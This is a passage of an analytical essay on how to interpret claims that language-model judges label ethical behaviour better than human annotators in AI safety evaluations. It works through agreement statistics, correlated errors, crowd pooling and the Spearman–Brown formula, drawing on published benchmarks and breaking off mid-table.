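# What beating the average human annotator licenses when models label ethical behaviour

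## What is compared when a model is said to label ethics better than people?

A safety evaluation of an AI system estimates how often the system behaves badly, for example by lying to a user, helping with a crime, or encouraging a lonely person to depend on a chatbot. The evaluation uses text, which may be a conversation, a choice in a story, or a trajectory (the list of steps a model takes toward a goal). Before anyone can count violations, someone has to mark each piece of conduct as acceptable or not. A person who does this is called an annotator. Increasingly, a large language model, the same kind of program as the systems under test, does it instead and is called a labelling model.

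Researchers use models to label text mainly because there is too much of it for people to label. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, to see whether the reasoning contains harmful material even when the answer looks safe. The study put 41,000 prompts to each of 15 models and scored both the reasoning and the answer under twenty safety principles, producing about 1.2 million texts and nearly 25 million scores. Someone reading one text a minute would need roughly ten working years to read them all. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them, also reports using a model because manual annotation was not feasible at that scale.

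Evaluators usually check a labelling model by having people label a small sample and comparing the two sets of labels. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total. The other 95% have only the model's label, so the reader's confidence in those labels depends on the results from the sample.

### Labels fixed in advance and labels made on the spot

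Evaluations use labelling models at one of two points. The first is before any models are tested, when the evaluator fixes a scenario and labels every action available in it. MACHIAVELLI is an early example. A developer who rebuilt this benchmark in 2026 describes it as a set of choose-your-own-adventure games in which an agent pursues achievements and is scored on how often it kills, steals or spies. A language model labelled the actions as ethical or unethical, and the developer says its labels correlated well with human labels. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model labelled actions better than a person, which the developer does not say.

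With labels of this kind, scoring a new model only requires looking up the labels for its actions. A wrong label affects the score of every model that takes the same action, although models that reach different scenes will encounter different labelling errors.

*BabelSafe* (2026) also fixes its labels beforehand. Its items are queries and responses in 13 language settings, each paired with a rule extracted from AI regulations and policy documents. Several models label each item, and the benchmark keeps only items on which a majority agrees, which presumably removes some of the hardest cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) takes its labels from how the text was made. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote pairs of trajectories for the same task, one ethical and one pursuing a hidden unethical objective. The 1,000 trajectories cover academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. A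 tested model sees only the steps before the first overtly unethical one and must predict how the trajectory ends.

In the other setting, the tested model produces text and a second model, the judge, then labels it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reads chatbot responses and decides whether they break any of nine design requirements, such as not flattering the user and not professing feelings. Unlike with fixed labels, the judge's mistakes can depend on which model wrote the text.

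The choice of judge also affects the measured violation rates. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro re-scored the same *EUDAIMONIA* responses, the ranking of the tested models barely changed (the rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.96). But GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every tested model, by 2.1 to 12.8 percentage points. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 broke the requirements 28.5% of the time according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4.

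### Counting errors on 100 actions

Suppose we have 100 actions, each with a reference label, which is a label we agree to treat as correct. A model labels the same actions.

| | Reference: violation | Reference: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the action | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Model leaves it unflagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate, the true share of violations, is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the labeller flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of acceptable actions that it does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Even at these rates, more than half of the 17 flags are wrong, and a safety score based on these labels would show a violation rate of 17% instead of the reference rate of 10%.

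*PreAct-Bench* contains a similar calculation with a base rate of 8%, its estimate of the share of real user queries that are malicious. In every 100 queries, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch about 7 of the 8 malicious ones and raise about 9 false alarms, so only 44% of its flags would be right.

Published error rates do not always use these denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. It reported a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it explained as the judge missing one violation in ten, and a false positive rate of 3.7%. Both percentages are shares of all 270 responses (26 misses and 10 false alarms). Together with the reported precision (94.4% of flags were right), these counts imply about 195 true violations and 75 acceptable responses. On the usual definitions, the judge missed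 about 13% of violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of acceptable responses. The second figure is more than three times the reported 3.7%, although the paper describes the judge as rarely too strict.

All of this takes the reference as given. Two further terms, reliability and validity, describe the quality of the labels themselves. Reliability is how far repeated or independent labels of the same item agree, and validity is how far the labels capture the property we care about. An annotator who flags every text that mentions a weapon will give the same answers next week, and so will anyone else who follows that rule. Their labels are highly reliable but poor evidence of whether the conduct was harmful.

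### Why raw agreement misleads

Reliability is the easier of the two to measure, because it requires only two labellers and the same items, with no reference. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but when violations are rare, a labeller that never flags anything scores very well. In the table above, the model agrees with the reference on 89 actions out of 100, while a labeller that never flags anything would agree with it on 90.

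Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement above chance that two labellers achieve, where chance agreement is calculated from how often each of them flags. The model flags 17% of actions and the reference flags 10%, so they would agree by chance on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90, or 76.4%, of actions. They agree on 89%, which is 12.6 of the 23.6 possible points above chance. Kappa is therefore about 0.53 for the model, compared with zero for the labeller that never flags.

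Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with graded scales. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Neither measure takes into account why two labellers agree, so a mistake they both make counts as agreement.

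Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests models in the role of a mental health counsellor, and it checked its judge against two experts. The judge agreed with the first expert 86.8% of the time, which the paper calls strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.327. The printed figures imply that both called 75 exchanges harmful and 4 harmless, while only the expert called 7 harmful and only the judge called 5 harmful. Because harmless exchanges were rare, chance alone would give about 80% agreement on such a sample. The judge flagged five of the nine exchanges that the expert considered harmless. With the second expert, raw agreement was lower, at 80.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.387, so which expert the judge matches better depends on the measure used.

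Kappa also has a weakness, since it changes with the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model in the table would score about 0.70 instead of 0.53 if half of the actions were violations. A kappa from a balanced validation sample therefore does not apply to a stream of outputs in which violations are rare. Some studies, such as *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralizing language, prefer PABAK, a variant that adjusts kappa for prevalence and bias. For yes-or-no labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at one half, which makes it raw agreement on a different scale. In the example above, PABAK is 0.78 for the model and 0.80 for the labeller that never flags.

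### Four comparisons that sound alike

"The model labels better than people" can mean any of four findings. They are based on different measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The most literal reading is that the model and the human annotators are compared against the same reference. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used more than 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people, who marked whether tweets, news passages and Reddit comments express moral values such as care or fairness. They inferred a probable true label for each text from the pattern of agreement, treated each language model as another annotator, and ranked the models and people together. The models typically ranked in the top quarter. The task was to identify moral values in a text, which is quite different from judging whether conduct is wrong.

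The ranking also uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't show which kind of error a labeller makes more often. People missed 52.7% of the moral content on average and the models missed 19.4%, but people raised false alarms on 10.1% of the remaining texts and the models on 16.1%. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms could therefore prefer the people.

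In *PreAct-Bench*, whether people or models label better depends on how much of the conduct they see. Scores are F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. When evaluators saw only the innocent-looking opening steps, people averaged 0.907, GPT-5-mini 0.852, and the best model that had not written the data 0.839. When they also saw the overtly unethical steps, people scored between 0.76 and 0.86 depending on the domain, and four general-purpose models scored between 0.925 and 1.0.

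**Model–human agreement against human–human agreement.** The evaluator checks whether a model agrees with a person as often as a second person would, without using reference labels. For *PreAct-Bench*, the sample was 40 of the 200 trajectories in each of the five domains, with at least two annotators for each, all with a degree. Average alpha was 0.464 between people and 0.624 between people and GPT-5-mini's labels. The agreement with GPT-5-mini was higher in every domain, from cybersecurity (0.359 against 0.434) to politics (0.536 against 0.745). The paper concludes that this confirms the labels are valid.

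I would read the result more narrowly, for two reasons.

The annotators saw only the opening steps, whereas GPT-5-mini's labels were set when the trajectories were written, with the hidden objective in its instructions. The figure shows that people can often recover the intended label. That is some evidence for the label, but no evidence that GPT-5-mini judges conduct better than a person does. The benchmark's builders also dropped annotators whose F1 fell below 0.3. If they measured F1 against those same labels, the filter favours people who agree with GPT-5-mini. The builders acknowledge a potential circularity, because one model family supplied both the data and the labels.

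Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having people and models score the same texts with the same rubric. Three people and two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, rated 80 samples on a five-point severity scale under each of the twenty principles. For the yes-or-no label "unsafe" (a score of 4 or 5), average kappa on reasoning was 0.623 between two people and 0.708 between a judge and a person. On final answers, it was 0.683 and 0.741, respectively. Judge-person pairs also had higher exact agreement and raw-score correlation than pairs of people.

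However, the sample is small. The paper counts 1,600 scores per annotator, but the twenty scores for each text are not independent, so together they carry much less information than 1,600 independent scores would. The samples were balanced across types of failure, while most outputs in the full study were harmless. Both judges were also among the 15 tested models.

Other studies find no advantage for the model. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of annotators agreed on 86.7% of 180 responses, and the best of three model judges agreed with them on 82.2%. Results varied widely by requirement. On professed emotion, that judge agreed with annotators more often than they agreed with each other (92.5% against 85.0%), but on flattery it agreed with them far less often (70.0% against 90.0%). In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, agreement between the model and people was almost equal to agreement between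 people.

| Study | Statistic | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PreAct-Bench* | alpha | 0.464 | 0.624 |
| Li and colleagues, reasoning | kappa | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Li and colleagues, final answers | kappa | 0.683 | 0.741 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | kappa | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, best judge | kappa | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The model scores higher than people in some of these studies and lower in others. This may be partly because of how closely the annotators agree with each other. When they agree closely, as in *EUDAIMONIA*, a model needs a high score to beat them, but a modest score can be enough when they don't.

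A model can be compared with a pooled label, which combines several annotators' labels into one, for instance by majority vote. In *BabelSafe*, ten people labelled each of 260 sampled responses. The benchmark's own labels, which came from models, matched the individual annotators 72.6% of the time and the majority of the same ten people 82.7% of the time, even though ties counted as failures. Agreement was higher with the majority because a majority vote cancels some individual errors. For the same reason, a model that beats a typical annotator may still do worse than the majority vote of ten.

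*MHSafeEval* and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* both compare their model judges with specialists. In *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer settled the final labels, and the judge's agreement with them reached a kappa of 0.64. Experts can be a harder standard than the people a study happens to recruit. For *The Moralization Corpus*, three experts and two student assistants marked 150 passages as moralizing or not. The models agreed with each other about as well as the five annotators did overall, but less well than the three experts did. It is harder to say whether anyone counts as an expert on ethics itself, because some disagreement about ethics is not error.

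Papers tend to move quickly from any of these findings to a general endorsement. Li and colleagues call their scoring pipeline "a reliable proxy for human safety judgments". *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests whether persuasive prompts in Indian languages can talk models out of their safeguards, found agreement of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and people on safe-or-unsafe labels, and describes the judge as an "effective and scalable alternative to human annotation". Neither claim is absurd, but the evidence concerns labels on a sample, often measured against one person at a time, while evaluators use the judge to estimate how often each tested model misbehaves and which misbehaves least. The inference to examine is therefore that a judge's safety scores can be trusted because it beats the average annotator.

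## How much accuracy does beating one annotator show?

Beating a typical annotator means more when that annotator is accurate, and one person working alone can be a low standard. The case where labellers make mistakes independently is the simplest to work out and the most favourable to the usual reading of the comparison.

### One annotator against a vote

If each annotator labels 80% of actions correctly and a model labels 85% correctly, the model beats every annotator but loses to a majority vote of any three, assuming the annotators make errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2% of actions) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%), which makes 89.6% in total. A majority vote of five is right on 94.2%.

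This arithmetic assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true label, one annotator's mistakes don't help predict another's. Results of this kind go back to Condorcet, who concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that very large ones are almost never wrong. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) limits the claim for majority voting to suitable circumstances and describes both of Condorcet's conclusions as controversial.

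Annotators who have read the same guidelines, or who trust the same reassuring phrases, may well make the same mistakes. Suppose everyone mislabels the same 10% of actions, and each annotator is independently right on 88.9% of the rest. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority vote of three is right only 86.9% of the time, a vote of five is right 89.0% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 90%.

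Some indirect evidence suggests that real annotators' errors overlap in this way. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets labelled by people. It found that Dawid–Skene, which combines labels by assuming that annotators make errors independently, tended to be overconfident, meaning that its labels were right less often than its probabilities implied. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but other faults in the method could too.

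### Agreement without a reference

Several of the studies described earlier compare agreement rates instead of accuracy. In the same example, if half of the actions are violations and errors are independent, two annotators agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so 68% of the time. The model and an annotator agree 71% of the time. The model's five-point advantage in accuracy shrinks to three points in agreement because the annotator it is compared with is sometimes wrong. Even a perfect model would agree with these annotators only 80% of the time.

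The general version uses correlations. Rescale every set of labels to have mean zero and variance one, and write T for the true label. A person's label is then hT + e, where h is its correlation with the truth and e is the person's error. The model's label is mT + u, where m is the model's correlation with the truth and u is its error. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other, only the truth connects any two labels, so

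- the correlation between two people is h × h = h²;
- the correlation between the model and a person is h × m.

The model's correlation with a person, hm, is larger than the correlation between two people, h², exactly when m is larger than h. In the example, h is 0.6 and m is 0.7, so two people correlate at 0.36 and the model correlates with a person at 0.42. Under these assumptions, the comparison identifies the better labeller, and dividing hm by h recovers m. Psychologists call the shrinkage from m to hm attenuation.

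*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) proves the equivalent result for yes-or-no labels at any base rate. If labels are coded as +1 and −1, and two independent labellers have balanced accuracies a and b, the covariance between their labels is (2a − 1)(2b − 1) times a factor that depends only on the base rate. This factor is the same for every pair of labellers, so it cancels when we compare one pair with another.

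However, when violations are rare, a model can score higher than a person on kappa or correlation and still make more errors. In the earlier table of 100 actions, ten of them violations, the model labelled 89 correctly, and its labels correlate with the reference at 0.56. A very cautious annotator who flagged only two actions, both of them violations, would label 92 correctly, but their correlation would be only 0.43.

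The formulas also explain how a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, cite 20 real systems that exceeded the agreement between annotators, which many researchers treat as the ceiling for a model. To reproduce the effect in a simulation, they created two noisy annotators who followed the same underlying rule, trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels, and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, average kappa was about 0.16 between the annotators and 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

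If errors are independent, agreement between people is h² and the ceiling is h. A kappa of 0.16 between people therefore implies a ceiling of about 0.40, above the model's 0.35. The model did well because training on many noisy labels averaged out much of the noise. In further simulations, it could fall behind the annotators if it lacked information that they relied on heavily. Something similar could happen to a judge that sees a transcript without the context that makes the conduct wrong.

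### How many people is the model worth?

Since m can be estimated, it is natural to ask how many people would have to pool their labels to do as well. Averaging k labels keeps the part that comes from the truth and divides the variance of the independent errors by k. If one label has reliability r, which here equals h², the average has reliability

r / (r + (1 − r)/k), or equivalently kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

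This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. The square root of the result is the pool's correlation with the truth.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a dataset of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity in meaning. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the 13-person average had a reliability of 0.95. They also recruited two new groups and compared the groups' averages. Agreement rose from 0.574 with one rating from each group to 0.940 with 13, and the formula predicted the whole curve closely from only two ratings per pair. Word similarity is an easier case than ethics, because we have less reason to expect large groups of people to be wrong together. The formula is for averages, and Wong and Paritosh say they know of no counterpart for majority votes on yes-or-no labels.

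*PreAct-Bench* reports an alpha of 0.464 between people and 0.624 between people and GPT-5-mini's labels. The paper only compares these two numbers, while the calculation below uses them to go further. The calculation is approximate because it treats alpha as a correlation. Alpha also falls when two labellers flag at different rates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses how label imbalance and missing data affect such measures.

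If the errors are independent, h is the square root of 0.464, or about 0.68, and m is 0.624 divided by 0.68, or about 0.92. The table gives the equivalent figures for pools of people.

| People averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the truth | Expected agreement with one further person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.579 |
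| 6 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.645 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.681 |

So GPT-5-mini's labels would be about as good as the average of six people's labels. That is a much stronger claim than saying they are better than one person's, and if it were well supported, it would be a good reason to use the model's labels.

The estimate of how many people the model is worth isn't secure, partly because the last column covers such a narrow range, from 0.464 for one person to 0.681 for an unlimited crowd. People labelled 200 trajectories in all, so the model's figure of 0.624 could plausibly have a standard error of about 0.05. Lowering the figure by that much would make the model worth about three people, and raising it by that much would make it worth more than fifty.

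The results by domain are another reason for caution. The same calculation gives m of about 0.89 for academia (equivalent to roughly three people), 0.88 for law and contracts (roughly four) and 0.72 for cybersecurity (roughly two). But it gives 1.02 for politics and 1.06 for daily life, and a correlation can't exceed 1. With 40 trajectories per domain, chance might explain this. The filter on low-scoring annotators could also have raised agreement with GPT-5-mini, or the assumption of independent errors could be wrong.

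### When the model makes the same mistakes as people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and an official-sounding phrase could lead both a model and an annotator to judge behaviour too leniently. If so, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is hm + c, where c is the covariance of their errors. The study measures only this sum, so its results can't distinguish an accurate model from one that shares people's mistakes.

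If c is 0.10 on the standardised scale, only 0.524 of the observed 0.624 comes from the truth. This lowers m from 0.92 to about 0.77, and the model is worth 1.7 people instead of six. The correlation between the two sets of errors would need to be only about 0.21 for this to happen. If c were 0.16, shared error would account for the whole difference between 0.464 and 0.624, and the model would be no better than one annotator.

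People can also share errors with each other, which changes the result in the other direction. Suppose c is 0.10 for every pair, whether two people or a person and the model. Then h falls to 0.60 and m to 0.87. But pooling helps much less, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Even an unlimited crowd would reach a correlation of only 0.89 with the truth, and matching the model would take about 29 people.

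| Assumed error covariance | Person's correlation with truth | Model's correlation with truth | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.92 | 6 |
| 0.10 between model and person | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 0.16 between model and person | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.10 between every pair | 0.60 | 0.87 | 29 |

All four rows fit the published figures equally well. The model in the last row is less accurate than the one in the first, yet it takes more people to match it, so the number of people needed to match a model does not measure its accuracy.

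Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived a formula for the resulting error. If the two tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is generally too low. If they share errors, the formula gains a covariance term, and the measured sensitivity can be too high.

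Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are violations. An annotator flags 80 of the violations and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 acceptable actions. A model has a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If we use the annotator's 125 flags as the reference and errors are independent, the model matches about 68 of them, for an apparent sensitivity of 55%. If the model instead repeats all 45 of the annotator's false alarms, it matches 109, and its apparent sensitivity rises to 87% even though its true error rates are the same.

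Noisy references can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three model judges rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 between the judges but 0.09 between the people. The judges' ratings correlated weakly with the average of the three people's ratings (0.16 to 0.33), and the paper concludes that the judges were consistent with a shared model pattern and not with human judgement. That may be right, and the case clearly shows that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are correct. But if alpha between people is 0.09, Spearman–Brown puts the reliability of a three-person average at about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. The human ratings are therefore too noisy to show how good or bad the judges are.

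Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a more cautious test that needs no reference labels. They define the average annotator as one drawn at random from the group and prove two bounds. The average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators, provided that annotators who are right tend to be right together. The model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the pooled label. If the model's lower bound is higher than the average annotator's upper bound, the model beats the average annotator.

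In the running example, annotators agree 68% of the time, so the average accuracy of a large group of them is at most about 82.5%. The model is more accurate than the average annotator, but it agrees with a three-person majority only 77.7% of the time, which is too low to show this. Its agreement must be measured against a seven-person majority to reach 82.7% and just pass the test.

The second bound assumes that, for yes-or-no labels, the model is right at least half the time when the pooled label is wrong. A model that is misled by the same things as the annotators would break this condition. Xu and colleagues checked it by asking people and image models to name the most common colour or shape in a picture, where the right answer is known. The condition held, though only by 57.9% to 42.1% for their weaker model on shapes. They recommend collecting a small set of trusted labels to check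 the assumptions wherever possible. I expect this to matter more for ethical labels than for counting shapes, because mistakes about ethics are more likely to be shared.

### Who is in the average

A model can really beat the average annotator and still be less accurate than many annotators. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven people marked noun phrases in 100 sentences, and their F1 scores against a reference ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, with a mean of 89.3. A model scoring 90 would beat the mean but score below four of the seven. An evaluator who could hire those four would have little reason to prefer the model for its accuracy, though it might be cheaper.

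Careless workers make the average easier to beat. If four careful annotators are right 90% of the time and a fifth guesses, their average accuracy is 82%, so a model at 85% beats the average while being worse than four of the five. The agreement comparison has the same fault. With balanced labels and independent errors, pairs of people agree 69.2% of the time on average, and the model agrees with people 72.4% of the time. Without the guesser, people agree with each other 82% of the time but with the model only 78%.

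Screening annotators has the opposite effect. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before they could continue. The main task was to score answers against a known correct answer, which is more clear-cut than judging ethics. Average kappa between people was 0.801. Of the 54 model judges tested, the study classes four as "super-consistent", and the highest kappa among those four was 0.813. A small margin over screened annotators is a better sign of accuracy than a larger margin over careless ones, although Han and colleagues caution that such consistency could come from oversimplifying complex judgements.

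### Comparing a person with a pool

Some studies compare the model with a pooled label but compare people only with each other. This favours the model, because almost any competent labeller will agree more with a pooled label than with one person.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that when judging which of two arguments was more persuasive, pairs of people agreed 56% of the time and the model agreed with the majority 72% of the time. If errors are independent and the options balanced, 56% agreement implies that each person is right about 67% of the time. Someone that accurate would agree with the majority of three others about 59% of the time, or about 67% if the majority were always right. So part of the 16-point gap arises because people were compared with each other and the model with a majority, although the model's 72% is higher than both 59% and 67%.

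*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) similarly compares a judge's correlation with the mean of 16 experts to the correlation between individual experts. If two experts typically correlated at 0.30, an expert no better than the rest would correlate at about 0.51 with the mean of 16 others.

The bias reverses if each person is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. Three people who label by tossing coins will each agree with their majority 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree. In the original example, an annotator who is right 80% of the time agrees with a three-person majority that includes their own vote 84% of the time. The model, which is right 85% of the time, agrees with the same majority only 77.7% of the time, so it appears less accurate than the annotator. The annotator agrees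 with a majority of three other people only 73.8% of the time, which puts the model ahead again.

Neuroscientists face the same issue when they estimate the ceiling on how well any model could predict brain activity from a group of subjects. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* includes each subject in the group average and notes that this biases the ceiling upward. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* calculates one estimate with everyone included, which should be too high, and another that leaves out one subject at a time, which should be too low.

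The leave-one-out comparison also works for annotators. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge scored 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa with the majority was 0.729, far above the average of 0.531 between two people. It is fairer to compare each scorer with a mean of other people's scores. The judge's correlation with the mean of all four people was 0.698, while each person's correlation with the mean of the other three ranged from 0.587 to 0.657. This still favours the judge slightly, because a mean of four is less noisy than a mean of three, but by Spearman–Brown the advantage is only about 0.02. The judge's kappa with individual people averaged 0.556, compared with 0.531 between two people. If errors are independent, that makes the judge worth slightly more than one human annotator.

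## How many pooled annotators does it take to match a model?

The estimate that GPT-5-mini's labels are worth six people came from a formula and two agreement figures in *PreAct-Bench*. A more direct method is to recruit people, pool their labels in groups of increasing size, and find the smallest group that does better than the model. Researchers have done this for ratings of words and judgements about toxic comments, and others have compared a model with one large crowd. No published study appears to have varied the number of people labelling ethical conduct, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

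### Counting the people

Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, asked how many people's ratings must be averaged to outdo GPT-4, and called the answer the "number needed to beat". The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its numbers are out of date, but the method works for any model.

Psycholinguists publish norms, which are average ratings of words by many people. Trott used four sets: how concrete a word is, how positive or negative it is (valence), how closely two uses of an ambiguous word are related, and how much a word sounds like what it means (iconicity). GPT-4 rated the items under nearly the same instructions as the original participants. Trott then recruited new participants, aiming for ten people per list, and each person rated one list of about 50 to 84 items. To avoid overstating how well GPT-4 compares with people, Trott removed participants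 whose ratings barely correlated with the norms and, in three of the four experiments, those who failed an attention check. For each list, Trott drew groups of k people from those who remained, averaged their ratings and correlated the average with the published norms. The number needed to beat is the smallest k at which the groups' correlation is significantly higher than GPT-4's.

| Rating | One person's correlation with the norms | GPT-4's correlation | Number needed to beat | People needed to draw level if errors are independent |
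|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Concreteness | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Iconicity | 0.37 | 0.60 | 5 to 8 | 4.1 |
| Valence | 0.55 | 0.75 | 11 | 3.1 |

The last column, which is not from Trott, comes from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the two correlations, allowing for the norms themselves being averages of between 11 and 34 people. Rounded up to the next whole number, its values match Trott's results for relatedness and concreteness, and the lower of Trott's two figures for iconicity. The formula therefore predicts quite well how many real people are needed, at least for tasks like these.

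Valence is the exception, perhaps because people share mistakes about it, which would make pooling less effective. The sampling probably matters too. The test of 11-person groups seems to have used 512 groups, and Trott capped each list at 500 groups, so most of the 512 probably came from a single list of about 50 words.

The number needed to beat was above one in all four cases. This was partly to be expected, because Trott chose these ratings after earlier results suggested that GPT-4 matched the norms better than individual people did. Those results came from *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024), where GPT-4's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.86 for similarity to 0.39 for semantic dominance. Trott did not calculate the number needed to beat for the ratings with weaker correlations.

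The number of annotators needed also depends on the statistic. The table uses rank correlations. With Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, GPT-4 was no better than one person on relatedness, while no group of any size beat it on valence.

### The rule for combining labels

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) developed a more general version that needs no published norms. They hold back one rater, combine the labels of a panel of k others, and score both the panel and the model against the held-back rater. The panel's score usually rises with k, and the model's "rater equivalence" is the k at which the panel's score reaches the model's. It can be a fraction. For example, 1.96 means a panel with two raters on 96% of items and one on the rest.

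Resnick and colleagues warn that combining labels poorly makes the panel look weak, so the model seems to match more people than it does. This effect can be very large for moral labels. In Skorski and Landowska's study of moral values, people missed 52.7% of moral content and had a false alarm rate of 10.1%, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 69%, compared with 82% for the models.

Suppose every annotator has exactly these average error rates and their errors are independent. A majority vote of five people then misses 55% of the moral content, slightly more than one person does, because each annotator is more likely to overlook a moral value than to notice it. The vote almost never raises a false alarm, but its balanced accuracy is only 72%. Adding more people lowers that accuracy, and no number of people could match the model by majority vote.

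Now suppose the same five people need only two votes to flag a text. They miss 22% of the moral content, raise false alarms on 8% of the other texts, and reach a balanced accuracy of 85%, which is better than the model's. Under this rule, the model's accuracy falls between that of four and five people, but under a majority vote it beats a group of any size. If an evaluator's annotators tend to overlook subtle violations, a majority vote would likewise miss most of those violations however many people voted.

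Some evidence suggests that the annotators overlooked moral content. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert sided with the models in most cases.

### A full crowdsourcing pipeline

Several early studies reported that GPT-4 labelled text better than crowd workers. Critics objected that these studies looked at individual workers, often without the quality control that a real project would use. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared GPT-4 with a whole pipeline. The team had 415 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, sort 3,177 segments of biomedical abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. Each segment received 20 labels through each of two interfaces,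 for a total of 127,080 labels. The team posted the work in batches, removed poor workers between batches, and tried eight algorithms for combining the labels. The reference labels came from a biomedical expert who had helped design the categories.

GPT-4 was right on 83.6% of segments and the best version of the pipeline on 81.5%. Pooling therefore doesn't always overturn a model's lead, even when competent people run the project.

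Most workers labelled only 20% to 30% of segments correctly, when choosing at random among the five categories would give 20%. A plain majority vote of all the workers reached 47.7% on one interface and 44.2% on the other. The best result, 81.5%, came from one-coin Dawid–Skene, an algorithm that estimates a single accuracy for each worker from the pattern of agreement and gives better workers more weight. It reached only 51.7% on the better interface until the team discarded every label from workers they had removed at any stage.

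The 81.5% was also the highest result from 48 combinations of interface, cleaning method and algorithm, and He and colleagues identified it by comparing each result with the expert's labels. A team without expert labels wouldn't know which combination to choose, so in this respect the comparison favours the crowd.

But the crowd was weak. One of the researchers, a doctoral student in informatics who knew the labelling scheme well, labelled all the abstracts alone and was right on 85.9% of segments, which was better than both GPT-4 and the pooled crowd. Saying that a model matches 20 annotators therefore tells us little unless we also know who the annotators are.

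On other tasks, pooling does reverse the result. Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, used seven older datasets: one asked whether a sentence follows from another, and six were short quizzes. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, beat the average worker on all seven at its least random setting. An algorithm that estimates each worker's ability and each item's difficulty then pooled the workers' labels, and the pooled crowd overtook the model on three datasets:

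| Task | Average worker | Pooled crowd | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 83.7% | 92.8% | 85.9% |
| Word analogies | 25.6% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
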